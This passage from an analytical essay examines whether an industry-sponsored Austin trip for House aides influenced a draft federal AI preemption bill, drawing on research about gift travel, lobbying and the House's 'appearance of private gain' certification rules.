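McGee and Moniz (2022), in *Gift Travel in the U.S. House of Representatives*, collected data on privately paid trips from 2007 to 2019 and interviewed former members, aides and people who worked for sponsors. Members who took trips tended to be more effective legislators, especially if they were Democrats. Legislative effectiveness usually means how far members get their own bills through Congress.

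McGee and Moniz think members travel because they believe they will see the real effects of policy and get to know colleagues. Sponsors want to persuade members and build relationships that shape later coalitions. Both sets of motives could apply to the Austin trip. But energetic members may take more trips, so the travel might not be what makes them effective. The finding also concerns members, who, unlike aides, can introduce bills, and it doesn't show whether the trip sponsors wanted the bills those members passed.

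Some of a trip's benefit may come from time spent with the other travellers. Roll Call's *Lawmakers who travel together legislate together* (2025) described research that linked lawmakers' shared overseas trips to later cooperation, including across party lines. An aide told the researchers that being "out of your element in a group" makes it easier to get past political differences. In Austin, two Energy and Commerce lawyers who probably worked for opposite parties spent three days together. If they later found it easier to negotiate an AI bill, the trip would have affected legislation even if no company had persuaded them of anything.

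Slower effects of paid access are harder to study. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked aides to estimate how many of their constituents supported five policies and compared the answers with polling. For example, 91% of the aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups made larger errors. In an experiment in the same survey, aides were more likely to consider letters representative of their constituents when they came from businesses than when they came from ordinary people.

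The link between business contact and larger errors is only a correlation, and the aides' own opinions also influenced their estimates. But it suggests that someone who hears about state AI laws mainly from companies may underestimate how much voters like those laws. Serlin and You (2025) point out in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation* that lobbying can pull legislators away from their constituents only if the lobbying group wants something those constituents don't. For example, a Texas member whose constituents work at the Samsung factory may not be misrepresenting anyone by supporting a tax credit for it.

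There is less evidence on capture in AI policy specifically. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in 2024, and most thought companies influenced policy by shaping which issues got attention. Interviews like these can reveal a concern, but they can't measure how much influence companies have. The effect of one trip is also hard to isolate because the same offices receive many invitations. The Innovative Future Collective's tours over the previous year took aides to Google and Amazon as well (Sludge, 2026), so an aide who came to share Google's view of state laws could have picked it up on several occasions.

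### The week between the trip and the draft

Shaw implied a link between the trip and the draft based on their timing. The timing supports that link only if the two events would have been less likely to happen so close together if the trip had no influence. There are good reasons to think they would have been just as likely to.

Sludge counted nearly 4,000 privately paid trips in the House in 2023 and 2024, or almost 40 a week. Even if most of those were individuals travelling in the same few groups, a major bill will often come out shortly after a trip sponsor has taken relevant aides somewhere. Sponsors also prefer weeks when the House isn't voting, which is why the institute moved the Austin trip when the House changed its calendar. Members probably prefer to release bills when their colleagues are back in Washington. A draft that appears a week after a trip may therefore reflect only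 the House's schedule.

The short gap is also slight evidence against influence. For a conversation in Austin to change the text, an aide would have had to take the idea to the negotiators, who would have had to agree on it and have lawyers redraft the clause. That could happen in a few working days, but a month would be more plausible. Most of the 269 pages almost certainly existed before the aides left.

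Other people were also trying to influence the text. The day before the release, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the Speaker, the Senate Democratic leader and House Democrats working on AI. Even proof that the industry had obtained a late change would therefore not show that the Austin trip caused it.

The CES electronics show in January 2024 offers a better case for inferring influence from timing. On a panel there, the chief counsel of an Energy and Commerce subcommittee called for a federal privacy law. Three months later, the committee's chair and her Senate counterpart released a draft that would override state privacy laws, as the show's organiser, the Consumer Technology Association, had wanted. The Howard Center for Investigative Journalism described this sequence in detail. Unlike in the Austin case,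 the gap was long enough for redrafting and the counsel worked for the chair who released the draft. But the counsel was already arguing for a privacy law at the show, and the association had lobbied on privacy for at least a decade. The show may have helped people who already agreed with each other to work together, which would be a subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense.

The Austin trip had more chance of affecting what happened after 4 June, but the signs that it did are weak so far. Lieu came out against the draft a week after the trip, which his legislative director attended. The shorter FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, kept the mandatory audits, and at least one opponent of preemption preferred it to the draft. If the trip had given the industry much influence over the text, the changes would probably have gone the other way. The three Energy and Commerce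 lawyers had no committee vote to prepare for, so any effect of the trip on amendments and votes remains untested.

### Evidence that would show an effect

An earlier draft could show which clauses changed after the trip, but not why, because the White House or OpenAI might have asked for the same change. Proving that the trip caused a change would also require a message in which a traveller passed on a host's request.

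A change in the aides' contacts would be easier to detect. Their calendars and emails might show that they spoke to AMD or Samsung more often after the trip. Comparing them with the 65 invitees who declined would help, but people who accept such invitations are probably already more interested in technology. The two aides who accepted and then dropped out would be a fairer comparison, but two people are too few to establish anything.

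The most convincing method would be a lottery. If 30 aides accepted an invitation to a trip with 15 places, the sponsor could choose the travellers at random, and researchers could then compare what the two groups' offices did. A single trip would still be far too small. Suppose a trip raised the share of offices that cosponsored a bill from 16% to 27%, roughly the unadjusted gap that Camp and colleagues found for the legislative aide's briefings. Researchers would need about 240 offices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and the House has only 435 voting members. They would have to combine many trips over several years. Sponsors have little reason to take part, because a finding of no effect would suggest they were wasting their money and a large effect would embarrass them.

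### The appearance of private gain

Some critics think trips like this are wrong even if nobody can prove they influence anything. House rules partly reflect that view. On the forms the Clerk of the House published, the member who employs an aide must certify before the trip, and again afterwards, that accepting it does not make the aide appear to be "using public office for private gain."

Private gain means a personal benefit, such as a free holiday. The standard concerns how the trip looks, so an aide could violate it without doing any favours in return. The forms don't specify whose impression counts. Ethics rules for the federal executive branch refer to a reasonable person who knows the relevant facts, and that is a sensible test here too. The Austin agenda listed two hotel nights, some good meals and a twelve-hour Wednesday that included a tour of an Amazon warehouse. Few people who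 read it would call the trip a holiday, so the members were probably right to sign.

The certification covers only what the aide gains, not whether the sponsor gains influence, which was the subject of Sludge's article. The House Ethics Committee gives a broader reason for restricting gifts on its website, which Sludge has quoted: the public has a right to expect officials who "are not influenced by gifts or favors." A trip that satisfies the certification can still be hard to reconcile with that principle.

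The case for judging trips by appearances is mainly practical, because evidence of influence is so hard to get that a rule requiring it would almost never apply. Voters can't listen in on a dinner, so they have to decide whether to trust a law based on what they can see. Officials can usually avoid a bad appearance with little trouble, for instance by having Congress pay. Under a similar rule, judges must withdraw from a case if people could reasonably question their impartiality, even if the judges would have been fair.

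But the House applies its standard weakly because members judge their own employees. In 2006, a critic told the Center for Public Integrity that the ethics committees had "a basic conflict of interest" in deciding which trips were legitimate. Members have a more direct conflict when they certify trips for aides they hired and want to keep happy.

The main objection is that appearances can mislead. Someone who read only Sludge's headline would think that the people who wrote the AI bill had taken a trip at the industry's expense. The filings make the trip look considerably better, since no known author of the draft went. If a casual reader's impression were enough, a mistaken article could make a proper trip improper. Requiring the observer to know the facts mostly solves that problem.

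Some of the most effective influence looks harmless or is invisible, so a ban on everything that looks bad would miss it. A sponsor who pays for a trip has to disclose the agenda, the guest list and how much it spent on each traveller, while a chief executive who visits the Speaker's office does not. Under such a ban, companies might rely more on private meetings, and reporters would have less to check. Altman's talks with congressional leaders, which required no travel filing, probably gave OpenAI a better chance to influence the bill than the Austin hosts had.
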